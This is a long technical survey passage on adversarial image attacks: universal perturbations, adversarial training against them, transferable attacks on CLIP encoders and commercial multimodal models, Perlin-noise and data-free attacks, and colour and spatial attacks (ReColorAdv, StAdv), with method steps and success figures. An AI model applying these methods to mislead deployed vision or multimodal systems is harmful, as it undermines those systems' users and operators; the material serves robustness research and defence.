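| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 82.0% | 53.6% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 88.5% | 58.0% | 45.5% |

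The perturbations fooled classifiers almost as often on new images in the validation set as on the sample. They transferred less well to other networks, with fooling rates from 39.2% to 74.0% across all pairs of different networks. NIST takes this as a sign that models trained for the same task learn similar decision boundaries.

The attacker does not need much data either. A perturbation computed from 500 images, fewer than one per class, changed GoogLeNet's label on more than 30% of the validation images.

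A network has many universal perturbations. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the sample, they obtained clearly different patterns for GoogLeNet, with a normalised inner product of at most 0.1 between any two (identical patterns would give 1). But images from most classes moved to only a handful of dominant labels, which the algorithm found without anyone choosing them. The researchers suspect these labels occupy large regions of image space.

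Fooling rates somewhat overstate the danger of universal perturbations, for two reasons. First, they include images the classifier already got wrong, and changing one wrong label to another does little harm. CaffeNet misclassified 42.6% of unaltered ImageNet images. Second, universal perturbations have to be larger than ones made for a single image. *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) reports that an ℓ∞ limit of 2 is often enough to do considerable damage on ImageNet with a separate perturbation for each image, whereas work on universal perturbations has generally used 10.

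### Shared directions near different images

The change that DeepFool computes for an image is perpendicular to the decision boundary where the two meet, so its direction shows which way the boundary faces there. If the boundary faced a random direction near each image, a fixed pattern could do little better than random noise. Only a small part of a random vector points in any particular direction, so noise has to be about √d times as long as the shortest change that misleads the classifier, where d is the number of features. For most ImageNet images, that is an ℓ2 norm of about 20,000. The universal perturbations had a norm one tenth as large.

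Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues inferred that the boundaries near different images must have directions in common. To check, they collected the DeepFool directions for a set of validation images on CaffeNet, scaled each to length one, and computed the singular values of the collection. Singular values measure how much of a set of vectors lies along each of a series of perpendicular directions, in decreasing order. The values fell much faster for CaffeNet than they do for random vectors, so most of the directions lie close to a space with far fewer dimensions than an image has.

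If that space explains universal perturbations, even a random vector drawn from it should work fairly well. The team drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the space spanned by the first 100 singular directions and added it to images they had not used to find the space. It changed the label on nearly 38% of them, compared with 10% for a random vector of the same length drawn from the full space.

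This is good evidence for shared directions, but they explain only part of the effect. The algorithm's own perturbation misled the network on 85% of images at the same length, so picking the right direction within the space roughly doubles the attacker's success rate. The test covered only one network. It also doesn't show why training should align the boundaries, which later work on non-robust features tries to explain.

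A linear classifier with two labels is the extreme case, since its boundary is one flat surface and the shortest change that misleads it lies along the same line for every input. But as the example with 10,000 features showed, a single shift misleads such a classifier on only one of its two classes. This limit matters little with 1,000 labels, because one pattern can push images of nearly every class towards a few labels and fail on the images that already belong there. This would fit the dominant labels, although Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues do not draw the connection.

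Later work is consistent with the geometric account. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, describes a method that doesn't need to loop through images one by one. It measures how the outputs of a layer inside the network respond to each input feature, and uses the leading singular vector of the matrix of these responses as the perturbation. The method reaches fairly high fooling rates with only a small number of images, as one would expect if the directions are shared across images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and other researchers also proved in 2017 that small universal perturbations exist when the curvature of the decision boundaries satisfies certain conditions. Other attackers work without images, or even without the model.

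### Training against universal perturbations

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried to defend VGG-F by training it on perturbed images. They computed ten universal perturbations for the network and trained it for five more passes over the data, adding one of the ten to each image with probability one half. A newly computed perturbation had a fooling rate of 76.2% on the retrained network, down from 93.7% before retraining. A second round, with ten new perturbations, raised the rate to 80.0%, and further rounds did not bring it below 76.2%.

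The ten perturbations stayed fixed while the network changed, so the network could learn to resist those patterns and remain vulnerable to others. Updating the perturbation continually during training would be a better defense, but the original algorithm is far too slow for that because it runs DeepFool on one image at a time.

Shafahi and colleagues removed the obstacle with a faster attack. They look for the v within the limit that maximizes the classifier's average loss over the sample, using ordinary gradient steps on batches of images. The usual loss has no upper bound, so a single image can dominate a plain average. Suppose one perturbation misleads the model on one image out of ten, with a loss of 50, and another misleads it on nine, with a loss of 3 each. If the remaining losses are zero, the averages are 5 and 2.7, and the attacker would choose the perturbation that works on only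 one image. Shafahi and colleagues therefore cap each image's loss. With a cap of 9, the averages become 0.9 and 2.7, and the attacker would choose the other perturbation. On the network Inception-V3, the attack was more effective with the cap than without it.

Both attacks made ten passes over the same 5,000 images. The comparison uses accuracy instead of the fooling rate, because the fooling rate can rise when a perturbation corrects a mistake. VGG-16 classified 70.9% of unaltered validation images correctly, 36.0% after the older attack and 22.5% after the new one. The new attack took 953 seconds to compute, and the older one took 6,076. On Inception-V1, the new attack was about twenty times faster and cut accuracy to 19.8%, compared with 40.7% for the older one.

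With an attack this cheap, the defender can train against it. The goal is to find network weights w that keep the loss low even under the worst universal perturbation:

min over w, max over ‖v‖ ≤ ε, of the average loss on x + v

Shafahi and colleagues update a single perturbation v throughout training, so that it adapts as the network changes. For each batch of images, they first adjust the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images, then move v by one sign-gradient step to raise the loss, and clip v to the size limit. This takes twice as much computation as ordinary training. A variant that gets both gradients from the same computation adds almost none.

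On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8 on the 0–255 scale, the strongest universal attack on each network left these accuracies:

| Training method | Ordinary images | Universal attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| Per-image attacks, one gradient step | 91.4% | 51.0% |
| Per-image attacks, seven gradient steps | 87.3% | 86.1% |
| Universal perturbation | 93.5% | 91.8% |
| Universal perturbation, low-cost variant | 93.5% | 86.1% |

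A universal attack is a restricted kind of per-image attack, so a network that resists every per-image change within the limit also resists every universal one. Results from the seven-step training show this, but that method needs about four times as much computation as universal training and loses eight points of accuracy on ordinary images. A defender who expects only universal perturbations is better off training against those.

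On ImageNet, AlexNet's accuracy under attack rose from 3.9% to 42.0%, but its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 56.4% to 49.5%. The variant that needs less computation reached only 28.3% under attack. ResNet-101, a much larger network, went from 7.2% to 74.4% under attack, which suggests that larger networks lose less accuracy on ordinary images in exchange for robustness.

The defence also does little against attackers who can compute a new perturbation for each image. When Shafahi and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 network this way, using 20 steps of projected gradient descent, its accuracy dropped to 17.2%. The defence suits systems whose attackers must prepare one pattern in advance.

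### Universal perturbations against vision-language models

Attackers have since turned from classifiers with a fixed list of labels to models that connect images with text. Many of these models build on CLIP, which trains an image encoder and a text encoder together. Each encoder turns its input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and training brings the embeddings of a picture and its caption close together. CLIP can then classify an image by finding the label name whose embedding is nearest. Developers of large vision-language models often reuse a CLIP image encoder to process pictures, so a perturbation that disturbs CLIP encoders in general may disturb all the systems built on them.

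Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, looked for one perturbation that would work on unfamiliar images, data sets, encoders and tasks at once. Their goal for v is simple: the embedding of x + v should be as unlike the embedding of x as possible, for every image x and every encoder the attacker can download. The limit was 12/255. Computing gradients for dozens of encoders at every step is expensive, so they used only a few at a time and chose them by a score:

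score of encoder i = Rᵢ + √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

Rᵢ is a running average of how similar the two embeddings still are for that encoder, nᵢ counts how often the attack has used it, and n is the total count. An encoder scores high if it has resisted the perturbation or if the attack has rarely used it.

They tested the result on nine encoders outside the pool and on four vision-language models whose image encoders were also outside it. The success rate is the share of the original performance that the attack destroys, so a fall in accuracy from 80% to 20% counts as 75%.

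| Encoders in the pool | Classification, average of eight data sets | Image captions, BLIP-2 | Image captions, LLaVA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% | 18.9% | 9.4% |
| 16 | 69.2% | 44.8% | 21.0% |
| 32 | 73.6% | 52.9% | 24.2% |
| 64 | 75.6% | 64.1% | 29.6% |

The best earlier universal attack reached 51.6% on classification. Against the vision-language models, success with the largest pool ranged from 67.3% for BLIP-2 to 4.0% for MiniGPT-4, both on VizWiz, a set of questions about images.

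In Huang and colleagues' results, most of the attack's success comes from the size of the encoder pool, although they credit much of it to their scoring rule. When they picked encoders at random from a pool of 16, the average success on classification was 66.9%, only 2.3 points lower than with the scoring rule. Going from one encoder to 16 added more than 20 points. Selecting a few encoders does save computing time. With the pool of 16, using one encoder per step took 0.3 days on a graphics processor and did about as well as using all 16 together, which took 8 days.

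The patterns carry traces of the training data. Many look to people like buildings mixed with nonsense lettering, although CLIP encoders match some of them to unrelated ideas such as cheese. When Huang and colleagues used encoders trained on remote sensing images, the perturbations resembled those images. The team has published a collection of the perturbations that anybody can use.

X-Transfer mostly degrades a model's answers. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried the harder task of making commercial models describe any picture as if it were a particular target image. For each target, they computed one perturbation from 20 source images, with a limit of 16/255, and added it to 30 other images. An attack succeeded when the commercial model's captions for the altered image and the target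 met a threshold of 0.3 on an automatic similarity score.

On new images, the attack succeeded 61.7% of the time with GPT-4o, 56.7% with Gemini 2.0 and 15.9% with Claude. The usual methods fit a perturbation to one image at a time. The strongest of them succeeded 93.0% of the time with GPT-4o on those images, but only 3.3% of the time when the attacker reused the perturbations on others. The threshold for success is lenient, however. Only 52.0% of GPT-4o's captions for new images contained at least one of the target's three keywords, and 9.9% contained all three.

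Lu and colleagues started from a plain universal attack, which succeeded on 38.0% of new images against GPT-4o, and improved it in two stages. First, they compared the altered image with several crops of the target at once, including one around the area that the substitute model weighted most, and gave more weight to the parts of the altered image that could plausibly match the target. This raised the rate to 52.0%. Second, they started each computation from a perturbation prepared on many other targets instead of from zero, which raised the rate to 61.7%. The prepared start helps most when the attacker can run only a few passes. After 50 passes, the rate was 54.7%, compared with 25.0% from zero.

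The number of source images mattered even more. Against GPT-4o, the attack succeeded on 9.0% of new images with two source images, 27.0% with five, 42.3% with ten and 61.7% with twenty. With few source images, the perturbation fits details of those images and usually fails on others. With two, it succeeded 95.0% of the time on the source images themselves.

Developers have since replaced the models behind these figures. The closest evidence for newer models comes from attacks that make a separate perturbation for each image. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% on three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Neither this result nor the similar results of Nie and colleagues show how well a single reusable pattern would work.

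Other researchers have adapted universal perturbations to situations where the attacker controls only part of the input. For instance, someone who posts pictures online cannot know which other pictures a model will read alongside them. In *LAMP*, Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues (2026) compute a small, fixed number of perturbations for models that take several images at once. They train the perturbations to draw the model's attention away from the text and unaltered images and towards the altered images, so that the error spreads. They also weaken the link between each altered image and its number in the sequence, so that the attack works in any position. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that adds one fixed pattern to every image and substitutes one fixed word into every text.

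Robots and video systems face similar attacks. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, optimised a single visible patch against models that turn camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. The patch transferred to other models, tasks and viewpoints, and worked in both simulation and physical trials. For models that follow an object's outline through a video, *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* (2026) reports a universal perturbation that does as much damage at a limit of 4/255 as the best earlier one did at 10/255.

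The NIST taxonomy classifies a universal perturbation computed with full access to a classifier as a functional attack and a white-box evasion attack on a predictive system (NISTAML.022). If an attacker transfers the perturbation to an unknown classifier, the attack is black-box evasion (NISTAML.025).

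## Noise patterns made without access to the model

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed their universal perturbations from a classifier's parameters and up to 10,000 training images, but many attackers have neither. In *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018) misled classifiers with textures from computer graphics, which anyone can generate without the model, its data or any queries. They tried this because universal perturbations often look like such textures.

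### How a program draws Perlin noise

Procedural noise is texture that a program computes from a short formula. One popular kind, Perlin noise, is a staple of film production because it makes surfaces look natural. A program draws it as follows:

1. Lay a square grid over the image and give each grid point a random direction.
2. For each pixel, find the four grid points around it. Each contributes a value that is zero at the grid point itself and rises in that point's direction.
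3. Blend the four values with the weight s(t) = 6t⁵ − 15t⁴ + 10t³, where t is the pixel's position across the grid square, from 0 to 1.
4. Add further layers, each on a grid with half the spacing of the one before. The number of layers is the number of octaves.
5. Replace the total S with sin(2πφS), where φ sets how thin the bands are. Co and colleagues added this step to give the pattern more edges.

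In a one-dimensional example, suppose grid points at 0 and 1 have slopes of +1 and −1. At position 0.25 they contribute 0.25 and 0.75, the weight is 0.104, and the blend is 0.25 + 0.104 × 0.5 = 0.302. At position 0.35 the blend is 0.421. With φ = 4, the sine turns these two values into about 0.96 and −0.91, so a gradual rise in the blend becomes a sharp change from a light band to a dark one.

Four numbers define a pattern: the grid spacing in each direction, the number of octaves and φ. An image for the classifier Inception v3 contains 268,203 colour values, so an attacker who adjusts each one separately has far more to search through.

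### How often random patterns work

Co and colleagues drew 1,000 Perlin patterns with random parameters, limited them to ε = 16 on the 0–255 scale, and added each one to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Their error rates include images that the classifier mislabels without any noise. Inception v3 mislabelled 22.3% of the unaltered images and 27.0% of the images with plain random noise of the same size. With Perlin noise, the median pattern produced 57.7% errors and the most effective one 73.2%. If the images mislabelled at the start stayed mislabelled, the median pattern caused errors on about 46% of the rest.

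The pattern that did best on Inception v3 also worked on the other networks. The table's last column gives the share of images for which at least one of the 1,000 patterns caused an error.

| Network | Errors, unaltered images | Errors, one pattern | Errors, any of 1,000 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 29.4% | 86.7% | 98.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 77.4% | 96.3% |
| Inception v3 | 22.3% | 73.2% | 93.6% |
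| Inception-ResNet v2 | 20.1% | 58.2% | 87.0% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 20.1% | 45.9% | 79.4% |

The adversarially trained network had learned from perturbations that its developers computed with the gradients of several models. This training helped only partly against Perlin noise. Thin bands did the most damage to the ordinary networks, whereas the adversarially trained one was more vulnerable to broad bands. Co and colleagues suspect that it had learned to resist only fine patterns because gradient attacks mostly produce those.

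### What queries add

An attacker who can query the classifier can search for better parameters. Co and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and then tries the parameters with the largest expected improvement. They tuned one pattern on a sample of 50 to 500 images and tested it on the 5,000 others. Error rates on Inception v3 reached 70.2% to 72.9%, about 12 to 15 percentage points above the median of the 1,000 random patterns but no higher than the best of them. The search settled within 100 steps, but each step tests the whole sample, so even 50 images can take 5,000 queries.

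Tuning a pattern for one image takes far fewer queries. With a cap of 100 queries per image, the attack misled Inception v3 on 91.6% of the images it had classified correctly, and successful attacks took seven queries on average. Choosing parameters at random took about 36 queries to reach the same success rate. A rival method that estimates gradients from queries succeeded on 36.7% of images under the same cap.

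The small search space also limits the attack's success rate. Raising the cap to 1,000 queries lifted the Perlin attack only to 92.8%, while the rival attack reached 96.9% with a cap of 10,000 and an average of 888 queries. The tuned Perlin attack also needs the classifier's probabilities, whereas trying random patterns requires only the label.

### Why the patterns might work

All five networks are convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across the image. After training on photographs, the filters in the early layers detect simple features such as edges, stripes and patches of colour, and later layers combine the results. Co and colleagues argue that procedural noise fills an image with these simple features, whatever the picture shows. They link this to non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict a label but that a small change can reverse, and suggest that all classes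 share some of these patterns.

Several of their results fit this account. For about 80% of the Perlin patterns, the most common wrong label went to at most 10% of the images, so the noise rarely imitates one particular class. Patterns that worked well on one network usually worked well on the others. Perlin patterns also worked against YOLO v3, which locates objects as well as naming them. Three quarters of them at least halved its standard accuracy score, and it missed most of the people.

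The evidence is indirect. It consists of correlations and the noise's resemblance to perturbations that other researchers had aimed at early layers. If the account is right, models built for new tasks could have the same weakness, because developers often reuse the early layers of an ImageNet network.

### With the model but without its data

Mopuri and Garg (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*, had already attacked the layers directly. Their attacker has the whole model but no training images. They feed the network the perturbation v alone and adjust it to make the outputs of every convolutional layer as large as possible:

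minimise −log(l₁ × l₂ × … × l_K), with ‖v‖∞ within the limit

Here lᵢ is the mean output of layer i. The formula multiplies the means instead of adding them so that no layer's mean stays low. Means of 1 and 9 have the same sum as 5 and 5, but their product is 9 instead of 25. Adding the finished perturbation to a photograph is meant to produce spurious outputs that drown out what the layers would otherwise detect.

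Computing the perturbation for GoogLeNet took about two minutes, compared with nearly four hours for the algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. But the perturbations were weaker, and with the same limit of 10, their fooling rate was about 12 points lower on the small networks CaffeNet and VGG-F, 22 points lower on GoogLeNet and 34 points lower on VGG-19. Mopuri and Garg also used 1,000 held-out images to choose which version of the perturbation to keep, so the method was not entirely data-free.

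They also ran the older algorithm on photographs of places to attack networks trained on ImageNet. Its fooling rate against GoogLeNet was 28.2%, half the 56.4% that their own method reached with no images. This suggested that using no images worked better than using unrelated ones.

### With the model and unrelated photographs

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, reached the opposite conclusion with a better method. They first examined how much an image and a perturbation each contribute to a classifier's answer. A classifier computes a score for every class before it picks a label. Zhang and colleagues recorded these scores for the image alone, the perturbation alone and the two added together. They then measured how closely the combined scores correlated with each of the other two sets, where 1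 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

Zhang and colleagues added ordinary random noise to a photograph, and VGG-19's scores for the noisy version had a correlation of 0.91 with its scores for the clean one. When they instead added a universal perturbation that pushes images towards the class "sea lion", the combined image's scores followed those of the perturbation and had almost no correlation with the photograph's own scores. They concluded that a universal perturbation acts as the feature and the image as the noise.

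This dominance was clearest for universal perturbations with a chosen target class and weaker for those without a target. The opposite held for perturbations made for a single image, which scored like noise on their own and misled the network only in combination with that image.

If the image is only background to the perturbation, an attacker should be able to use any photographs in place of the training data. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a perturbation limit of 10. They repeatedly took a batch of photographs and adjusted the perturbation to raise the target class's score until it led the others by a set margin. Averaged over eight target classes, perturbations made with ImageNet's own training images changed 77.7% of GoogLeNet's labels and produced the target class 59.9% of the time. With COCO, a collection made for object detection, the figures were 76.8% and 59.8%. Photographs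 of places gave similar results.

So the attacker lost about one percentage point by not having the training data. Plain white images and random noise worked less well, so the background's content still matters somewhat. Full access to the target model matters far more for this attack. A perturbation made on ResNet-152 changed 42.4% of GoogLeNet's labels but produced the chosen class for only 0.07% of images.

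### Comparing what the attacker has

Attacks made without any images have improved a great deal since 2017. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (Lee, Song and Son, 2025) uses the unfinished perturbation as a source of images. A network may classify the whole pattern as "safe" (the strongbox) but enlarged pieces of it as "brain coral" or "puck". Lee and colleagues cut out such pieces, attack them as if they were photographs, and give more weight to those that are harder to attack. This fits the finding that universal perturbations contain features of their own.

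The next table compares attackers who know the whole model. The figures are fooling rates with a limit of 10.

| Network | Training images, Zhang and colleagues' untargeted attack | Unrelated photographs, Zhang and colleagues' targeted attack | No images, Mopuri and Garg | No images, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 88.9% | 76.8% | 56.4% | 81.4% |
| VGG-16 | 94.3% | 92.2% | 47.1% | 96.3% |
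| VGG-19 | 95.0% | 91.6% | 43.6% | 94.7% |

The gap between the first two columns overstates the value of training data, because the second attack also had to make the model predict a chosen class. Lee and colleagues make a fairer comparison between their attack, which uses no images, and SGA-UAP, a 2023 method that uses ImageNet data. When the attacker had the target model, their attack's fooling rates were 2 to 11 points lower than SGA-UAP's. When they made the perturbation on ResNet-152 and applied it to four other networks, their attack did better, averaging 77.7% against SGA-UAP's 69.1%.

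Inception v3 with a limit of 16 allows a rough comparison with Perlin noise.

| What the attacker has | Success on Inception v3 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (median random Perlin pattern) | 57.7% |
| Queries and 50 to 500 images (tuned Perlin pattern) | 70.2% to 72.9% |
| A different network, no images (Lee and colleagues) | 73.9% to 76.8% |
| Inception v3 itself, no images (Lee and colleagues) | 93.6% |

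The Perlin figures count all wrong labels, including those that were wrong before the attack, while the other two rows count only changed labels. The order is plausible even so. An attacker who knows the target's parameters scores roughly 20 points higher than one with queries or a substitute network, and an attacker with none of these still gets more than half of the images mislabelled.

### Current models

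Research from 2025 and 2026 confirms these findings for convolutional networks but weakens them for some newer designs. Lee and colleagues also attacked ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, and DeiT3, a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and relates each patch to all the others. With full access to the model but no images, their attack had a fooling rate of 86.6% on ConvNeXt-B and 9.5% on DeiT3. They attribute the difference to having designed their method for convolutional layers. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) notes that universal perturbations built for convolutional networks have limits on transformers.

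Some noise does fool transformers. *SPOOF* (2025) describes an attack that changes a few pixels at a time in a meaningless image until a classifier confidently names an object in it. The transformer ViT-B/16 was the easiest to fool, requiring far fewer queries than convolutional networks.

Larger models also seem to resist simple patterns better. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 classifiers with colour shifts, overlaid shapes and other changes that require no knowledge of the model. On average, these attacks succeeded about 50% of the time on ResNet-50 and 10.3% of the time on DINOv2-G, which has more than a billion parameters. Across the models, success rates were about 12.5 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in parameters. The tests did not include Perlin noise and set no limit on the size of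 a change, so they are only indirect evidence about procedural noise.

Attacks with few queries show the same decline. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) allowed 100 queries per image. MCGAttack, an earlier method that learns from substitute models, succeeded on 82.6% of images against ResNet-50 but on only 23.8% against Swin, a transformer. The paper's own method has a language model propose changes to the background, weather or surface material, and an image editor carry them out. It then keeps and combines the edits that bring the classifier closest to an error. This method succeeded on 89.3% of images against Swin, with an average of 13 queries per success. Much as with Perlin noise, the search is short because the attacker looks through a limited family of changes instead of every pixel. But the edits have no size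 limit and are easy to see.

Recent papers still use Perlin noise. *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025) tests a defence against it, and *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) shapes it into artificial fog to attack classifiers of satellite and aerial images.

Under the NIST taxonomy, procedural noise is black-box evasion (NISTAML.025), and it is also a functional attack when the attacker tunes one pattern for many images. Mopuri and Garg, Zhang and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues compute perturbations from a target's parameters. These are functional attacks too, but they assume white-box knowledge and belong to the general evasion class (NISTAML.022).

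## ReColorAdv: one colour function applied to every pixel

ReColorAdv changes a picture's colours by a single rule, so that every pixel of a certain red becomes the same lighter red. Universal perturbations and Perlin noise instead add a faint pattern to the picture. Laidlaw and Feizi built ReColorAdv in 2019 to test their functional threat model. They expected people to overlook such colour changes even when they are large, but later tests with human viewers have mostly contradicted this expectation.

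### Limits on the function

Under the functional threat model, the attacker replaces every feature x with f(x), using the same function f throughout. Without restrictions on f, the attacker could send every colour to the same grey and erase the picture. Laidlaw and Feizi therefore limit both size and smoothness:

- size: ‖f(x) − x‖ ≤ ε for every value x
- smoothness: ‖(f(x) − x) − (f(y) − y)‖ ≤ ε_smooth for any values x and y within a distance r of each other

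The size limit keeps any one colour from moving far, but with a limit of 0.10, f could still raise a grey of 0.50 to 0.60 and lower a grey of 0.51 to 0.41, which would make a plain wall look speckled. If ε_smooth is 0.02 and r is at least 0.01, the second grey has to rise by at least 0.08 when the first rises by 0.10.

Several earlier attacks also applied one colour function to every pixel, but their functions were much simpler. In 2018, Hosseini and Poovendran shifted the hue and saturation of every pixel by the same amounts. Other researchers stretched each colour channel linearly, f(x) = αx + β, or inverted it, f(x) = 1 − x. These attacks often produced green skies or purple grass.

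### How ReColorAdv finds its function

ReColorAdv treats each colour as a point in a three-dimensional space. The attacker needs full access to the classifier and proceeds as follows:

1. Lay a grid over the colour space and store a replacement colour for each grid point.
2. For a colour between grid points, blend the replacements at the eight surrounding corners, giving nearer corners more weight (trilinear interpolation).
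3. Recolour every pixel this way and compute the loss.
4. Adjust the stored colours along the gradient, and pull back any that exceed the size limit.
5. Repeat 300 times and keep the version with the lowest loss.

In one dimension, suppose the grid point 0.4 maps to 0.46 and 0.5 maps to 0.52. A value of 0.43 lies three tenths of the way from 0.4 to 0.5, so it maps to 0.46 + 0.3 × 0.06 = 0.478.

The loss has two parts:

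L_adv(f, x) + 0.05 × L_smooth(f)

L_adv is the correct label's score minus the highest score among the other labels, or zero if that difference is negative. L_smooth adds up the differences between the shifts of neighbouring grid points. It is only a penalty, so the attacker can break the smoothness rule but not the size limit. The penalty matters a good deal on small images. The grid has 16 × 32 × 32 = 16,384 points and a CIFAR-10 image has only 1,024 pixels, so without the penalty the function could change many pixels almost independently.

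Computers usually store colours as amounts of red, green and blue (RGB), but distances between RGB values match perceived differences poorly. Laidlaw and Feizi mostly used CIELUV, a colour space in which equal distances look roughly equally different. Its L axis measures brightness, and its U and V axes describe hue and colourfulness. They rescaled each axis to run from 0 to 1 and let a colour move by up to 0.06 along each, which is 6 units of L. They give the limit for U and V as 3 units, but their rescaling formula makes it 12. In RGB they allowed 0.1, about 25/255, which is roughly three times the usual additive limit of 8/255.

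RGB attacks left bright green patches in some pictures where CIELUV attacks looked more natural. The CIELUV attacks were also stronger, cutting an undefended network's accuracy to 4.4% with 100 steps of optimisation, compared with 8.2% for RGB. The grid is coarser along the brightness axis because a finer one sometimes turned the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple.

### Why combining two threat models allows more

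Laidlaw and Feizi proved that recolouring a picture and then adding small separate changes to its pixels can produce images that neither step could produce alone. Their theorem covers grayscale images with at least two pixels. Recolouring multiplies every pixel by the same factor, between 1 − ε₂ and 1 + ε₂, and the second step changes each pixel by up to ε₁. The theorem requires ε₂ to be larger than ε₁ and at least one pixel to be brighter than ε₁/ε₂.

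With an additive limit of 0.03 and a brightness limit of 10%, an attack can darken two pixels with the values (0.50, 0.80) by 10% to get (0.45, 0.72), then add 0.03 to the first to get (0.48, 0.72).

- The additive attacker alone cannot reach this result, because the second pixel has moved by 0.08 and the limit is 0.03.
- The functional attacker alone cannot reach it either. The second pixel requires a factor of 0.72/0.80 = 0.90 and the first requires 0.48/0.50 = 0.96, but both must share one factor.

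The general proof works the same way. Darkening by the full ε₂ moves a bright enough pixel by more than ε₁, and raising one other pixel means the pixels no longer share a common factor.

The example's brightness condition, a pixel above 0.30, is stricter than necessary. Two pixels at 0.20 can fall to 0.18 by darkening and then to 0.15 by subtraction. The total change of 0.05 exceeds the additive limit, and darkening by the equivalent factor of 0.75 would exceed the functional limit. With these limits, the conclusion holds for any image that is not entirely black.

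The theorem only compares sets of permitted images, so it cannot show that the extra images mislead a classifier. An additive limit of 0.13 would also include every image the combination allows here, but it would permit far more visible speckle.

### Moving pixels instead of recolouring them

Laidlaw and Feizi also combined ReColorAdv with StAdv, an attack that moves pixels. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) starts from the observation that shifting a whole picture by one pixel produces a large ℓ2 change that people hardly see. In StAdv, the pixel at position (u, v) of the altered image takes its value from position (u + Δu, v + Δv) of the original. The attacker chooses a pair (Δu, Δv) for every pixel, and the pairs form a flow field.

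The source position usually falls between pixels, so its value is a weighted average of the four nearest pixels. For example, along a single row, a position a quarter of the way from a pixel with value 0.2 to one with value 0.8 has the value 0.35. The attacker minimises a misclassification loss plus 0.05 times a penalty that grows when neighbouring pixels move differently. Laidlaw and Feizi modelled their colour penalty on this penalty.

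With full access to two CIFAR-10 networks, Xiao and colleagues produced their chosen wrong label on 99.56% and 98.84% of images. Against a smaller network adversarially trained with projected gradient descent, StAdv succeeded 49.2% of the time and a strong additive attack 21.4%. This comparison favours StAdv because the additive attack had a size limit of 8/255, while StAdv had only its penalty. Slightly blurring the altered pictures restored accuracy to about 50% on CIFAR-10, but when the attackers included the blur in their calculation, their success rate returned to nearly 100%.

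*STBA* (2024) describes a version for attackers who can only query the model. They move only the picture's fine detail and use the model's outputs to estimate the best flow field.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The figures are accuracies for versions of ResNet-32, a small convolutional network, that Laidlaw and Feizi attacked. The additive attacks had a limit of 8/255. TRADES, in the fifth row, is a form of adversarial training designed for additive changes.

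| Network | No attack | Colour | Additive | Spatial | Colour and additive | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 92.2% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained against colour changes | 88.7% | 45.8% | 5.7% | 3.6% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Trained against additive changes | 84.8% | 50.6% | 30.6% | 16.0% | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| Trained against all three together | 88.9% | 17.2% | 7.3% | 3.5% | 5.5% | 3.6% |
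| TRADES | 84.4% | 59.2% | 53.6% | 26.6% | 22.0% | 5.7% |
| Undefended, grayscale input | 88.3% | 4.1% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained against colour changes, grayscale input | 85.8% | 38.9% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

ReColorAdv removes nearly all of the undefended network's accuracy, but in every row the additive attack alone does more damage than the colour attack alone. ReColorAdv is therefore useful mainly for strengthening other attacks when combined with them.

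The TRADES row gives good evidence that the extra images in the theorem mislead a real network. If the combined attacker only used, for each picture, whichever of the colour and additive attacks worked by itself, the network would keep at least 59.2 + 53.6 − 84.4 = 28.4% accuracy, even if the two attacks never misled it on the same picture. The measured accuracy is 22.0%, so at least 6.4% of the test pictures withstood each attack separately but not the combination.

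Converting images to grayscale fails as a defence against ReColorAdv because the attack can also change brightness, which grayscale keeps. With grayscale conversion, the otherwise undefended network lost four percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images and gained about one point under attack. The network trained against colour changes became less robust.

The combined attacks are stronger when the attacker searches for longer. Against all three attacks together, the TRADES network kept 8.1% accuracy after 100 steps and 5.7% after 300.

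### Do people notice?

Laidlaw and Feizi measured how visible the changes were with LPIPS, which compares a neural network's internal responses to two pictures, but had not yet tested visibility with human viewers. Combining a colour attack with small additive changes made the attack much stronger, while the LPIPS distance rose only slightly and sometimes fell.

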